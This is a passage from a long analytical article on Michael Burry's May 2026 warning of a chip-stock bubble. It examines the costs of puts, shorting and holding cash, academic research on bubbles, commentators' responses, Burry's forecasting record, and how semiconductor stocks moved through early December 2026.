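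Puts on the whole market were cheaper. The VIX, which measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 options, was near a three-month low of 16.9% in early May (Xu, 2026, *Week of 5/4/2026*). By the following week, technology stocks had risen 20% in a month, while four of the index's eleven sectors had fallen (Xu, 2026, *Week of 5/11/2026*). When stocks move in opposite directions, their moves partly cancel out, so the index moves less. But S&P 500 puts might pay nothing if chip stocks fell and investors moved their money into banks and oil companies.

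Puts also have to be replaced when they expire. Buying a $10 put every eight months costs about $15 a year, or nearly 3% of the fund's price. An investor who is three years early would spend almost 9% on protection before it paid anything.

#### The risk of selling short

A direct short position has no expiry date, but its possible loss is unlimited. Micron's shares rose to nearly nine times their price in the year to 8 May. Someone who had sold $10,000 of them short at the start would have needed nearly $90,000 to buy them back, a loss of almost $80,000. The most they could have made was $10,000, if the shares had become worthless.

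A short position also grows as it loses money. If a stock falls by half, a $10,000 short position shrinks to $5,000, and each further 1% fall earns only $50. If the stock doubles, the position grows to $20,000, and each further 1% rise costs $200. As losses mount, the broker can demand more collateral and can close the position if the investor can't provide it.

In his 2 June post, Burry advised anyone who did sell short to cut losses quickly and never add to a losing position. But markets rise more often than they fall, and he warned that these small losses could become "death by a thousand cuts". "One can never make very much shorting," he wrote, although shorting had made him famous. He considered his bet against mortgage bonds an exception because it offered unusually large gains for a small cost. By August, he had a direct short position in SOXX worth about 7% of his portfolio, according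 to the broker INDmoney.

### Holding cash and waiting

Burry's alternative was to "raise cash" and buy again when prices were more attractive. Even if the rally lasted another year, he wrote, "the resolution will be to much lower prices."

This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because Burry set no firm deadline and didn't specify the level prices would fall below. If chip stocks doubled and then fell 40%, they would be much lower than at their peak but 20% higher than on 8 May. Burry could say he had predicted the fall, but readers who had sold on his advice would have been better off holding. An index as volatile as the SOX is almost certain to fall a long way from some future peak.

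A fair test of the forecast needs a date and a price level. If the year was a deadline and "much lower" means at least 30% below the 8 May close, the forecast was wrong unless the SOX drops below about 8,240 by May 2027. Burry's SOXX puts were a stricter test because they required a larger fall by January. But he can replace expiring puts with later ones, and according to Suresh, he had already exchanged his QQQ puts in June for some with a higher strike.

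Selling shares has no cost like an option premium, but the seller misses any further rise. The later the peak, the larger the fall has to be before selling pays off:

| Further rise after the sale | Fall needed to return to the sale price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Interest on cash, roughly 3.6% a year in the spring of 2026, made up for a little of this, but it was slightly less than inflation. Taxes could make selling more expensive. An investor who had bought SOXX at $200, sold at $520 and paid 15% tax on the gain would keep $472 per share. The fund would then have to fall 9% before the investor could buy back the same number of shares. An investor who held on would usually owe tax later, though.

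Ponsi calculated that the S&P 500 had gained about 66% since August 2023, when Burry's fund reported a bet against the index. Burry said such filings weren't predictions, but anyone who treated this one as advice to sell missed out on large gains.

Despite these costs, cash was the safer choice for most readers. An investor who sells too early misses a gain, but one who buys puts too early can lose the whole premium, and a short seller can lose more than the original stake. Readers who sold only their parabolic stocks would still benefit if the wider market rose.

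### Why professionals often don't bet against bubbles

Research on the dot-com years has badly weakened the argument that if stocks, including chip stocks, were clearly too expensive, professional investors would sell them short until prices fell back. Stefan Nagel, a finance professor then at Stanford, said in Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* that this had been "the main argument for why bubbles could not happen".

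#### Clients who leave

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why a fund manager may be unable to hold on to a good bet. Arbitrage here means betting that a wrong price will correct. Managers who do this mostly invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results.

Suppose a manager has $100 million and puts $50 million into a bet that loses 20%, or $10 million, because the price moves further from its true value. If clients then withdraw $2 for every $1 lost, the fund shrinks to $70 million. The bet is now more attractive because the price has further to come back, but the manager has less money for it and may have to close part of it at a loss.

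Burry had this problem before 2008 but not in 2026, when he no longer managed outside money. That made him better able to wait than most professionals, which is another reason his portfolio is a poor model for theirs.

#### Informed investors who wait

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why investors might stay in a market they know is too expensive. In their model, investors discover the bubble one after another, and none knows how many others have already noticed. The price collapses only when enough of them sell, so each tries to get out shortly before the others.

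If a stock gains 5% a month while the bubble lasts and loses 40% when it bursts, holding it for another month is profitable on average as long as the chance of a collapse that month is below about 11%. If investors expected a 40% monthly gain, like SOXX's in April, they could accept a chance of up to 50%, but nobody knows the real chance.

Public events can help investors sell at the same time, so in this model news can move prices much more than its content justifies. A famous investor's warning could have that effect even if it contained no new facts about chip companies. SOXX rose on 11 May, which suggests that Burry's warning didn't have that effect, at least at first.

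#### What hedge funds did in 1998–2000

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) used quarterly filings to study 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. It defined technology stocks as the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest price-to-sales ratios. In March 2000 these stocks made up 31% of the hedge funds' stock portfolios but 21% of the market.

The funds had raised their technology holdings from 16% to 29% of their portfolios in the third quarter of 1999. The technology group then nearly doubled by February. The filings left out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel checked whether the funds' returns rose and fell with technology stocks. They did, which means short positions hadn't canceled out the shares. Even funds that specialized in shorting didn't start betting heavily against technology until after July 1999.

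The managers seem to have traded skillfully. They usually reduced their holdings of each stock around its own peak, and their technology stocks beat similar ones by about 4.5% a quarter. Luck could explain some of that, because the data cover only 12 quarters. The funds also held 0.3% of all US shares, so they could hardly have stopped the bubble by themselves.

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management bet against the dot-com bubble too early. It sold nearly all its technology stocks in 1999, and its returns indicate that its Jaguar fund had a short position in them. Clients withdrew about a quarter of Jaguar's assets in the last three months of that year, even though Tiger had made them give longer notice. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology stocks began to fall.

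Stanley Druckenmiller, chief investment officer of George Soros's firm, also called the end of the bubble too early, in the spring of 1999, but then changed course. In the third quarter, the firm raised its technology holdings from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%. It gained from the final climb and attracted new money, then lost heavily after March 2000. Druckenmiller resigned that April, saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Soros's firm survived, so it suffered less from holding on too long than Tiger did from betting too early.

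Professional investors' large holdings of chip stocks in 2026 are weak evidence that the prices were fair, because these investors may have expected to sell before prices fell. Individual investors can't count on doing the same. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that when technology stocks turned down in March 2000, institutions sold and individuals bought faster than before, especially customers of discount brokers.

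## How investors and commentators answered

Few investors who answered Burry in May and June 2026 denied that the market resembled the late 1990s. They disagreed about which year it resembled and whether company profits made the resemblance harmless. Others dismissed the warning because of his record, which is less useful for judging it than his admirers and critics think.

### The same comparison with a later ending

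Paul Tudor Jones held a similar view to Burry's on almost everything except timing. Jones founded the hedge fund firm Tudor Investment and became famous by profiting from the stock market crash of October 1987. Financial News' *‘The Big Short’ Burry says the market feels like the final stage* (2026) presented both men's views, but Jones wasn't answering Burry, since he spoke on the television channel CNBC on Thursday 7 May, a day before Burry's post, according to Jain's *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code* (2026).

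Jones compared AI with Microsoft's early software in the 1980s and the commercial internet in the 1990s. He said each had lifted productivity and share prices for four to five and a half years. He thought the AI boom was 50% to 60% of the way through, with "another year or two to run". Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, however, the boom was nearly three and a half years old, which is 62% to 86% of a run that long and more than he estimated. That would leave seven months to two years, close to his "year or two". IBTimes UK's *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash* misreported his percentage, saying that the bull market had 50% to 60% more room to run.

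Jones said that if shares rose another 40%, the US stock market would be worth 300% to 350% of the country's annual output (GDP), and he expected "breathtaking" corrections from there (investingLive, 2026). That implies a ratio of roughly 215% to 250% in May, and Quartz (2026) reported 235% in late June. Warren Buffett once warned that investors were "playing with fire" when the ratio approached 200%. The ratio makes shares look somewhat more expensive than they are, because American companies earn a large part of their profits abroad and GDP includes only domestic output.

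After a 40% rise, a fall of 29% would bring the market back to its level in May. Someone who sold on Burry's advice could still come out ahead if Jones was right about everything, but only after a long and uncomfortable wait. Jones had bought more AI stocks, though he wouldn't say which ones or when. He was relying on his own ability to sell in time, which Burry had told his readers not to do.

Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that Jones already thought conditions were potentially "so much more" explosive than in 1999. Seven months later the S&P 500 was about 9% higher, and he still compared the market to where it had been about a year before the dot-com peak.

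Others who compared the AI market to the dot-com bubble chose different years. Emanuel's and Niles's views come from *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a survey of strategists published on 18 May.

| Who | Period that spring 2026 resembled | Time left before the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Burry | Last months of 1999–2000 | Minutes to a year |
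| Julian Emanuel, strategist at Evercore ISI | 1999 | Not given |
| Paul Tudor Jones | 1999, about a year before the peak | One to two years |
| Bayesian Investor, a blog | Late 1998 to fall 1999 | At least two months, possibly two years |
| Dan Niles, fund manager and former chip analyst | 1997 | Two to three years, if the comparison held |

Bayesian Investor had already started selling more AI stocks than it bought, though it expected prices to keep rising for a while. One of the blog's examples was a small memory-chip company whose shares had gained 408% since March on news that could explain perhaps 40%.

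All of these people were looking at the same prices, but their estimates of the peak's date spanned about three years. Chart overlays of the SOX implied dates six months apart.

### The case against the comparison

James DePorre, who writes for the subscription site TheStreet Pro, replied to Burry within hours. In *I Traded the Dot-Com Bubble and This AI Frenzy Is Different*, DePorre (2026) recalled that in 1999 cab drivers and hairdressers had stock tips, people quit their jobs to trade, and buyers couldn't imagine needing to sell. He wrote that those chasing AMD and Micron in May 2026 were anxious, "not euphoric", and that most of them planned to sell at the first sign of weakness.

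He may have been right about the mood, but it isn't reassuring. If most holders intend to sell as soon as a price stops rising, a small drop can quickly become a large one, which is how the bubble collapses in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

Other veterans remembered 1999 differently. Helene Meisler, who has analyzed stock charts for decades, told people who had missed that period, "This is what it was like." The investor Peter Boockvar quoted her in a market note that Kass (2026) reproduced on 11 May. Boockvar added that this was "not a bear call", because nobody knew which part of that period the market had reached. Emanuel said that relatives, doctors and Uber drivers were all talking about AI stocks, almost exactly the sign DePorre found missing.

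DePorre's second argument was that the money in 2026 was paying for data centers, chip factories and power plants, whose suppliers had contracts stretching years ahead. In 1999, he wrote, it had gone largely into software, advertising and companies such as Pets.com that had no path to a profit. This is a fair description of the dot-com startups, but it leaves out the telecom companies, which spent enormous sums on cable and equipment. Cisco and Lucent also had earnings and full order books. DePorre expected chip stocks to correct mainly by staying flat for a time, which would be unusually mild for an industry whose shares have halved several times since 1995.

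#### What the banks told their clients

Bank strategists mostly pointed to profits. On 13 May, Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,800 to 8,000, about 8% above the previous day's close, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley lifts S&P 500’s annual target on hopes of earnings-driven rallies* (2026). He expected the index's companies to earn 23% more per share than in 2025.

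A week later, in *The Case for Staying Bullish on Equities*, Wilson (2026) disputed the idea that investors were ignoring risks. The S&P 500 had fallen by less than 10% in the first quarter, he said, but roughly half the companies in the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the whole US market, had dropped 20% or more. The S&P 500's forward P/E had fallen 18% from its peak. In his view, investors had reacted to the war, the price of oil and the trouble in private credit before the spring rally.

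Wilson's argument is a good answer to Burry's complaint that prices no longer respond to anything, but a weaker one to his warning about parabolic stocks, because the shares that fell in the winter were mostly not the ones that soared in April. Wilson also advised clients to buy industrial, financial and consumer companies if prices fell, so an investor could have followed both men's advice by selling Micron and buying bank shares.

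Goldman Sachs was more cautious than its targets suggest. *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026), which the bank published on 28 May, attributed the year's rally entirely to profits and found that the usual signs of a market top were mostly absent. Its strategists expected the index to end the year at 8,000. But they noted that the forward P/E of 21 was higher than in 88% of the past 40 years, and they treated the surge in momentum stocks as a warning.

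Lichtenberg reported that Goldman's team, led by Ben Snider, also called the S&P 500 "one big trade". Technology had supplied 85% of the index's gain for the year, while the median company's shares were 13% below their 12-month high. Similar surges in momentum had preceded weak returns in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021. Awesome Capital's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) summarized a 5 June report in which Snider's team found that exuberance was rising but still below the levels of past bubbles.

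The profits these strategists relied on came largely from the spending that Burry distrusted. Goldman expected companies that benefit from AI construction to produce about half of the S&P 500's profit growth in 2026. Its forecast of $340 a share was 24% above 2025, so those companies accounted for about $33 of the increase. Excluding AI infrastructure and energy companies, analysts' forecasts for 2027 had barely changed since January. Strong profits were a reason for the rally, but they couldn't settle the dispute over whether chip orders would last.

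Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial compared the gains instead. The Nasdaq-100 had risen about 140% since ChatGPT appeared, against 1,090% between the debut of the Netscape browser and the dot-com peak. The comparison is misleading because it sets an unfinished boom against a complete one. In mid-1998, three and a half years after Netscape released its browser in December 1994, the Nasdaq-100 had gained roughly 200%, and most of its rise was still to come. At the same age, the AI boom was somewhat smaller than the internet boom, which is more consistent with Niles's view than with the claim that there was no bubble.

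Deutsche Bank also forecast 8,000 for the end of the year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’* that the bank called 2026 "1999 meets 1990, but hopefully not 1973". Rising oil prices helped cause recessions in 1990 and 1973.

Views from within Bank of America could support either side. On 11 May its brokerage arm, Merrill (2026), recommended holding more stocks than usual and said volatility might offer a chance to buy. Four days later Michael Hartnett, the bank's investment strategist, said the SOX semiconductor index was in "bubble territory".

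### Who else saw a bubble

As evidence, Hartnett cited the SOX chip index, which stood 62% above its 200-day average. According to the summary of his note in Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), he found only a few comparable episodes, including French shares at the height of the Mississippi bubble of 1720. The SOX had been at least 80% above its average in March 2000, so the reading was extreme but not a record.

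Hartnett didn't expect an immediate fall. He thought investors would hold on to their shares until a wave of large companies had gone public. But on 22 May his Bull & Bear Indicator, which combines measures of investors' optimism, reached its "sell" level. The indicator had signalled "sell" 17 times since 2002, and global stocks had lost an average of 2% to 3% in the following two to three months, according to *BofA’s Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). With only 17 cases, an average loss that small could easily be due to chance.

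The bank's monthly survey of fund managers supports his view of investors' mood. Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the managers between 8 and 14 May, the week of Burry's two posts, and found the largest monthly jump in their stock holdings since the survey's records began in 2001.

#### Owen Lamont's change of mind

One supporter was Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, who had argued in February that there was no bubble. He looks for four conditions to identify one: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising, new money from investors, and companies selling large amounts of stock. In February the fourth was missing, because companies were buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares. By June he was warning that "the season of chaos is at hand" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said 'no bubble'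 just sounded the alarm*).

What alarmed him was the difference between winning and losing stocks. Acadian's *The whirlwind is upon us* measures this as dispersion, the standard deviation of stocks' returns in a month, with larger companies counting for more:

dispersion = √(Σ *w*ᵢ × (*R*ᵢ − *R*)²)

Here *w*ᵢ is a company's share of the index, *R*ᵢ is its return and *R* is the return of the whole index. If an index holds two equal companies and one gains 20% while the other stays flat, dispersion is 10%. In the world stock index that Lamont uses, the highest months since 1995 were:

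| Month | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | 18.2% |
| February 2000 | 15.9% |
| May 2026 | 15.6% |
| April 2026 | 15.0% |
| April 2009 | 14.8% |
| Average, 1995–2026 | 7.6% |

Micron made up 0.6% of the world stock index at the start of May and gained 87.8% during the month, adding half a percentage point to the index's return. No other company that small had moved the index as much in more than 800,000 monthly observations.

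The table supports Burry less strongly than it appears to, because it also includes April 2009, the second month of a long recovery. Lamont considers dispersion only a minor symptom of a bubble. Dispersion was also very high on 9 November 2020, when news of a COVID vaccine sent Disney's shares up and Netflix's down. Those moves continued for months because the news was real. If April and May 2026 were like that day, the chip makers' gains would last.

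Lamont's other argument is more relevant to the banks' case. On 3 June he pointed out that analysts expected S&P 500 profits to grow 20.2% a year over the long term, above the 18.6% they had expected in 2000. Since 1985 analysts had predicted average growth of 13% a year, but profits had grown about 7% a year. If profits grew 7% a year for the next five years instead of 20.2%, they would end up 44% below the forecast.

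He still didn't declare a bubble, and his fourth condition was only partly in place. In late May, Goldman expected US companies to sell $675 billion of stock and convertible bonds in 2026, including a record $225 billion from companies going public. That total is still less than the $1 trillion of buybacks.

#### Competition, debt and deals

Some economists and investors thought AI would succeed but still disappoint its owners. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 19 May that Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the fund manager GMO, argued that AI was destroying the large technology companies' comfortable monopolies by forcing them to compete with one another. In June the *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington, made a similar case about Chinese developers, which charged $2 or $3 for an amount of AI output that cost $15 to $30 from the leading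 American companies. Both arguments are closer to Burry's reasoning about Palantir than to his charts.

CEPR also estimated the possible loss. US shares were worth close to $80 trillion, and if their Shiller P/E fell from 39.6 to its long-term average of just under 20, they would lose about $40 trillion, or almost $300,000 per household. CEPR added that nobody could know when this would happen. A small minority of households own most of those shares, so the average is a poor guide to a typical family's loss.

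Grantham defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. Grantham (2026) says in *Valuing AI* that GMO studied more than 300 such cases and found only a few in which the world had permanently changed. By his own account, though, US stocks had been at bubble levels for a long time. He called the market a bubble in January 2021, and the S&P 500 roughly doubled between then and May 2026.

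Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, was reminded of 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007, when business was excellent and trouble followed. "It's gung-ho, folks," he said on 27 May. He also thought that $10 trillion to $12 trillion of government borrowing had inflated company profits. The trouble after 1986 was fairly mild, as the S&P 500 ended 1987 slightly higher than it began despite the October crash. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, told Bloomberg on 3 June that his bubble measures were close to, but not at, their 1929 and 2000 levels. He expected a bubble to end when investors had to sell to pay debts or taxes.

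Boockvar's note of 11 May cited a statistic from the market researcher Jason Goepfert. The S&P 500 had hit a record high while 5% of its stocks fell to one-year lows, which had previously happened only in July 1929, January 1973 and December 1999. A severe fall began within about three months of each date. Boockvar admitted that the statistic scared him, but wrote that data mining was rampant and that he didn't necessarily expect such patterns to repeat. Three cases are a very small sample, and the 1929 case rests on a list of 90 stocks, of which only five had to hit lows to reach 5%.

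Doug Kass, the investor who reproduced the note, acted on his doubts on 11 May by selling short funds tracking the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, along with AMD at $464.15, Micron at $790.14 and Intel at $129.46. Burry had just told ordinary readers not to make this kind of bet. Kass published each price at the time, so his bets are easier to judge than most forecasts in this debate.

Mould of AJ Bell said in Lloyds Bank's *The foundations of the rally may not be as strong* that narrow markets eventually fall or broaden, "but no one knows when".

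### Burry's record

The oldest objection to Burry concerns his forecasting record. Ponsi reported a social media joke from the summer of 2026 that credited him with predicting 50 of the past two bear markets. DePorre called his record since 2008 "more mixed", and the Miami Herald judged that he tends to be right about the problem but early about the timing. *Folly of Forecasts, Big Short Edition* (2023) described a tally of Burry's predictions since 2015 by Adam Khoo, who teaches trading, which showed that markets had mostly not moved as Burry predicted.

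Burry answers, under the heading "About That Boy Who Cried Wolf", that he made far fewer predictions than people think. He lists the ones he stands by: 2000, 2007, 2019 ("helped by COVID"), the fall of the meme stocks he predicted in mid-2021, and a "bank stock run" in 2023. He adds that he described a bubble in index funds in 2017 without saying a crash was near. He blames the other supposed calls on reporters who misread his fund's filings.

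#### How reporters misread the filings

Investment managers with at least $100 million of US-listed shares must report their holdings each quarter on Form 13F. For an option, the manager enters the value of the shares it covers. The form doesn't include the option's price, strike or expiry date, and it leaves out short sales. Managers can file it up to 45 days after the quarter ends, by which time they may have sold everything on it.

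Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and spends $10 million on puts covering another $900 million. The fund can lose only $10 million on the puts, about 9% of its money, and the puts might even be insurance for shares the manager wants to keep. But its form lists $1 billion of holdings, 90% of them puts, so a reporter could easily mistake this for a bet of nine-tenths of the fund on a crash.

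In August 2023, reporters mistook the value of the shares covered by Burry's puts for the amount he had bet. His form showed puts covering $1.6 billion of two funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, and Moneyzine wrote that he was "betting over 90% of his portfolio on a market crash". Nobody outside his firm knew what the puts had cost. His next form showed that he had closed them by the end of September, when the S&P 500 was almost 4% lower than at the end of June, so the index's large gains since then don't show whether that bet made money. Headlines about his Nvidia and Palantir puts repeated the mistake in November 2025.

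Burry's defence is sound for those two episodes, but it doesn't cover the failed warnings he wrote himself. His list omits his prediction, made through 2022, of an "extended multiyear recession" (Fortune, 2023) and his post of 31 January 2023, which consisted of the single word "Sell".

#### What the market did next

The table shows the change in the S&P 500, excluding dividends, after each of his calls. He gives only the year for the 2000, 2007 and 2017 calls, so the change is measured from the end of March 2000, June 2007 and June 2017.

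| Date | What Burry said or did | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Warned about technology stocks | −3% | −23% | −23% |
| May 2005 | Began betting against mortgage bonds | +2% | +7% | +28% |
| 2007 | Expected a housing collapse | +2% | −15% | −39% |
| 2017 | Described a bubble in index funds | +4% | +12% | +21% |
| September 2019 | Repeated the index fund warning | +6% | +17% | +54% |
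| June 2021 | Predicted the "mother of all crashes" | +5% | −13% | +4% |
| 31 January 2023 | "Sell" | +2% | +19% | +48% |
| 30 March 2023 | "I was wrong to say sell" | +10% | +30% | +38% |
| November 2025 | Filing showed puts on Nvidia and Palantir | +1% | +8% after six months | – |

The S&P 500 is a poor test of several of these calls. Burry's 2005 bet was against mortgage bonds, and it paid off hugely even though stocks rose for more than two years first. In June 2021 he was writing about cryptocurrencies and meme stocks, the shares that small investors were promoting to one another online. One popular meme stock, the cinema chain AMC, lost about four-fifths of its value in the next year. By early July 2026, Palantir had fallen more than 30% and Nvidia about 5% since Burry disclosed his puts, according to Ponsi, while the index had risen.

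Burry's claim to have been right in 2019 is the weakest. Stocks fell by a third in February and March 2020, but a pandemic caused the fall, and the S&P 500 was 17% higher a year after his remarks about index funds. Burry says he meant that index funds would make crashes sharper. The speed of the 2020 fall is consistent with this, though stocks would probably have fallen fast without index funds.

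Burry retracted his January 2023 "Sell" warning within two months, before most of the gains that made it famous as a blunder. According to *Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame says he was ‘wrong’*, the S&P 500 reached 4,179.76 two days after the warning and then fell for several weeks. On 30 March, when he admitted the mistake and congratulated those who had bought instead, the index was still slightly lower than on the day of the warning, although ETF Stream reported that the Nasdaq-100 had closed 20% above its December low. Readers who sold in January and bought back in when he retracted the call would have lost almost nothing, but those who missed the retraction and stayed out would have missed the larger gains that followed.

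#### What six calls can show

Excluding the mortgage bet, the retraction and the filing, the table has six warnings. The market was lower a year after three of them. The S&P 500 has historically fallen in about a quarter of twelve-month periods, so random guessing would get three or more out of six right about 17% of the time. Three is more than guessing would be expected to get right, but the result is quite possibly luck.

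Burry's public record of three correct warnings out of six should only slightly change a reader's estimate of whether his next one will come true. If he is either guessing, with a 25% chance of being right each time, or skilled, with a 50% chance, a reader who initially considers the two equally likely would give his next warning a 37.5% chance of coming true. A skilled forecaster is about 2.4 times as likely as a guesser to get three out of six right, so the record raises the probability that Burry is skilled from 50% to 70%, and the probability that his next warning comes true by about five percentage points, to 43%.

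Even that score overstates Burry's record, because he chose most of the calls on the list himself. The start dates for three of the calls are guesses, and the score also depends on how long after each call the market is measured. The market was lower three months after only one of the six calls, and lower two years after only two of them.

The newsletter Market Mood reported a result much more flattering to Burry, finding that stocks fell in the week after about 75% of his bearish tweets since 2021. But many of those tweets date from 2022, when stocks fell in many weeks, and several warnings during one decline shouldn't count as separate successes. A week is also far too short to test a claim about the end of a bubble.

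Burry's investment results were better than his reputation as a forecaster. According to *Michael Burry vs SPY and QQQ*, $100 invested with Scion would have grown to about $261 in the five years to October 2023, compared with $162 in an S&P 500 fund and $209 in QQQ. In the last year of that period, Scion gained less than 1% while the S&P 500 fund gained 17%. Burry earned most of his returns by choosing shares, so they are better evidence that he can value a company than that he can predict the market.

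Forecasters famous for one spectacular prediction also warrant caution. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang compared economists' predictions and found that those who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes had worse records overall. People who often make extreme forecasts will occasionally be the only ones who are right.

A failed forecast is a weak reason to dismiss anyone in this debate, because both optimists and pessimists had made them. Wilson, who was optimistic in May 2026, had warned in early 2023 that stocks were in a "death zone", and by August the S&P 500 was up 20% for the year, according to Fortune (2023). Bloomberg's *BofA’s Hartnett Sees Big US Stock Rally Followed by Big Collapse* reported that Hartnett, who saw a bubble in 2026, had described the market of June 2023 as a "big rally before big collapse". The index rose 67%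 from then to 8 May 2026.

Burry's housing bet deserves more weight than the other calls because he based it on the documents behind individual mortgage bonds, so other people could have checked his reasoning before the outcome was clear. His work on Nvidia's supply commitments and the hyperscalers' depreciation is similar. His posts of 8 and 10 May relied mainly on the shape of a price chart and the mood on the radio, where he had no such advantage.

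## What chip stocks did after the warning

Chip stocks rose for another six weeks after Burry's warning, with the SOX index gaining 24% between 8 May and its record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June. By 4 December it had fallen 36% from that record to 9,362.48, about 20% below its 8 May close. A reader who sold chip stocks on the warning was behind in June and again at the end of September, but ahead by December.

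Reporters blamed almost every large fall in chip stocks on a different event. Some of those explanations did not match the trading well, and none of the events was a drop in chip orders.

### From the record to December

Most of the closes in this table come from Ehsan's market reports.

| Date | SOX | Change from 8 May | Change from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | about 11,770 | – | – |
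| 22 June | 14,634.72 | +24% | – |
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | +7% | −14% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | −9% | −27% |
| 5 November | 9,011.14 | −23% | −38% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | −14% | −31% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −29% | −43% |
| 23 November | 9,588.05 | −19% | −34% |
| 24 November | 8,832.50 | −25% | −40% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −15% | −32% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −20% | −36% |

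Chip stocks also fell sharply during the climb to the record. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, ranks 5 June, 17 days before the record, among the SOX's four worst days of the year, which means the index fell at least 7.9%.

The SOX fell 6.3% on 1 July and 5.5% on 2 July, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*. It lost 20.6% over the month, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Even if the index had ended June at its record high, that loss would have left it at about 11,620, slightly below its 8 May close. It recovered to 12,629 by the end of September, then fell by more than 10% in both October and November.

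The wider market peaked later than chip stocks and fell much less. The Nasdaq-100 reached its high on 6 October, three and a half months after the SOX, according to *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026). On 25 November it was briefly down 20% from that high, the usual definition of a bear market, before recovering most of the day's loss, according to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026). On 4 December it was near 26,890, about 13% below the high. The S&P 500 was at 7,751 on 10 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SOXX Archives*. By 4 December it had fallen to about 7,290, only 1.5% below its 8 May close.

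The fall was therefore about as narrow as the rise had been. It also differed from the fall in 2000, when chip stocks and the Nasdaq peaked on the same day.

### What people blamed

The SOX fell 3,266 points between 30 September and 4 December. More than half of that drop, 1,940 points, came in October, before the election, the turmoil at the top of Nvidia and the disappointing news about OpenAI.

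The October move in chip stocks had no obvious trigger. On 22 October, Thoelcke (2026), in *SOXX Is Splitting 3-for-1 Again*, told investors to watch for a large cloud company that kept its capital spending plans flat or cut them. Microsoft's spending plan for the year was $20 billion lower in October than in May, which may have worried some shareholders, but the four largest hyperscalers' combined plan was slightly higher.

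#### The election, 5 November

The SOX fell 12.25% on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, in its worst day since March 2020. Investors were weighing whether newly elected officials would restrict data center construction, according to Agence France-Presse, cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). Some winners had proposed pausing new projects, and opposition to data centers came from both parties. The agency also mentioned rising oil prices.

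The fear was reasonable, because state and local officials can block individual data centers, which would reduce demand for chips. But technology shares had risen after the election before they fell, so investors either changed their minds overnight or had other reasons to sell.

The pattern of losses also fits the explanation poorly. Nvidia got 93% of its October-quarter revenue from data centers, so it should have been among the hardest hit. But it fell 9.3%, while AMD fell 17.3%, Micron 17.5% and the equipment maker Lam Research 16.4%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Those three were on BTIG's May list of the ten best performers in the Nasdaq-100, and Nvidia wasn't. The election may have started the selling, but investors sold the spring's biggest winners hardest, which looks more like a reversal of momentum than a new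 estimate of how many data centers the country would build.

#### Nvidia's chief executive, 12–24 November

Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since co-founding it 33 years earlier, resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life. Almazora (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily and that the research firm Bernstein halved its price target for the shares. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* that the shares fell more than 14% when trading opened but soon recovered about half the loss.

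His departure hurt Nvidia more than chip stocks as a whole. The Nasdaq-100 rebounded the same day, and on 13 November the SOX semiconductor index closed 13% above its 5 November level.

The next large fall, 10.73% on 20 November, is the hardest to explain. The Korea Daily quotes Bloomberg as saying that investors were fleeing technology stocks because of concerns about AI, but this doesn't explain why the fall came on that particular Friday.

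Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the SOX rose 14.03%. His return can't account for most of that rise, because Nvidia made up roughly a tenth of the index and its shares would have had to more than double in a day to lift the SOX 14% by themselves. On Tuesday the index fell 7.88%, erasing nearly two-thirds of Monday's gain. Analog Devices reported record results but dropped 17% after forecasting a lower gross margin. A report then came out that the United States might raise tariffs on Asian countries, but Ehsan found nothing connecting it to Tuesday's losses.

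Since 1994, the SOX has only twice before gained at least 10% in one session and lost at least 7% in the next, in March 2020 and April 2025. Ehsan reads the 2026 reversal as a sign that the buyers weren't very committed. That may be right. Both earlier reversals came within days of the end of a slump, but two cases are too few to support either view.

#### OpenAI and a late filing, 4 December

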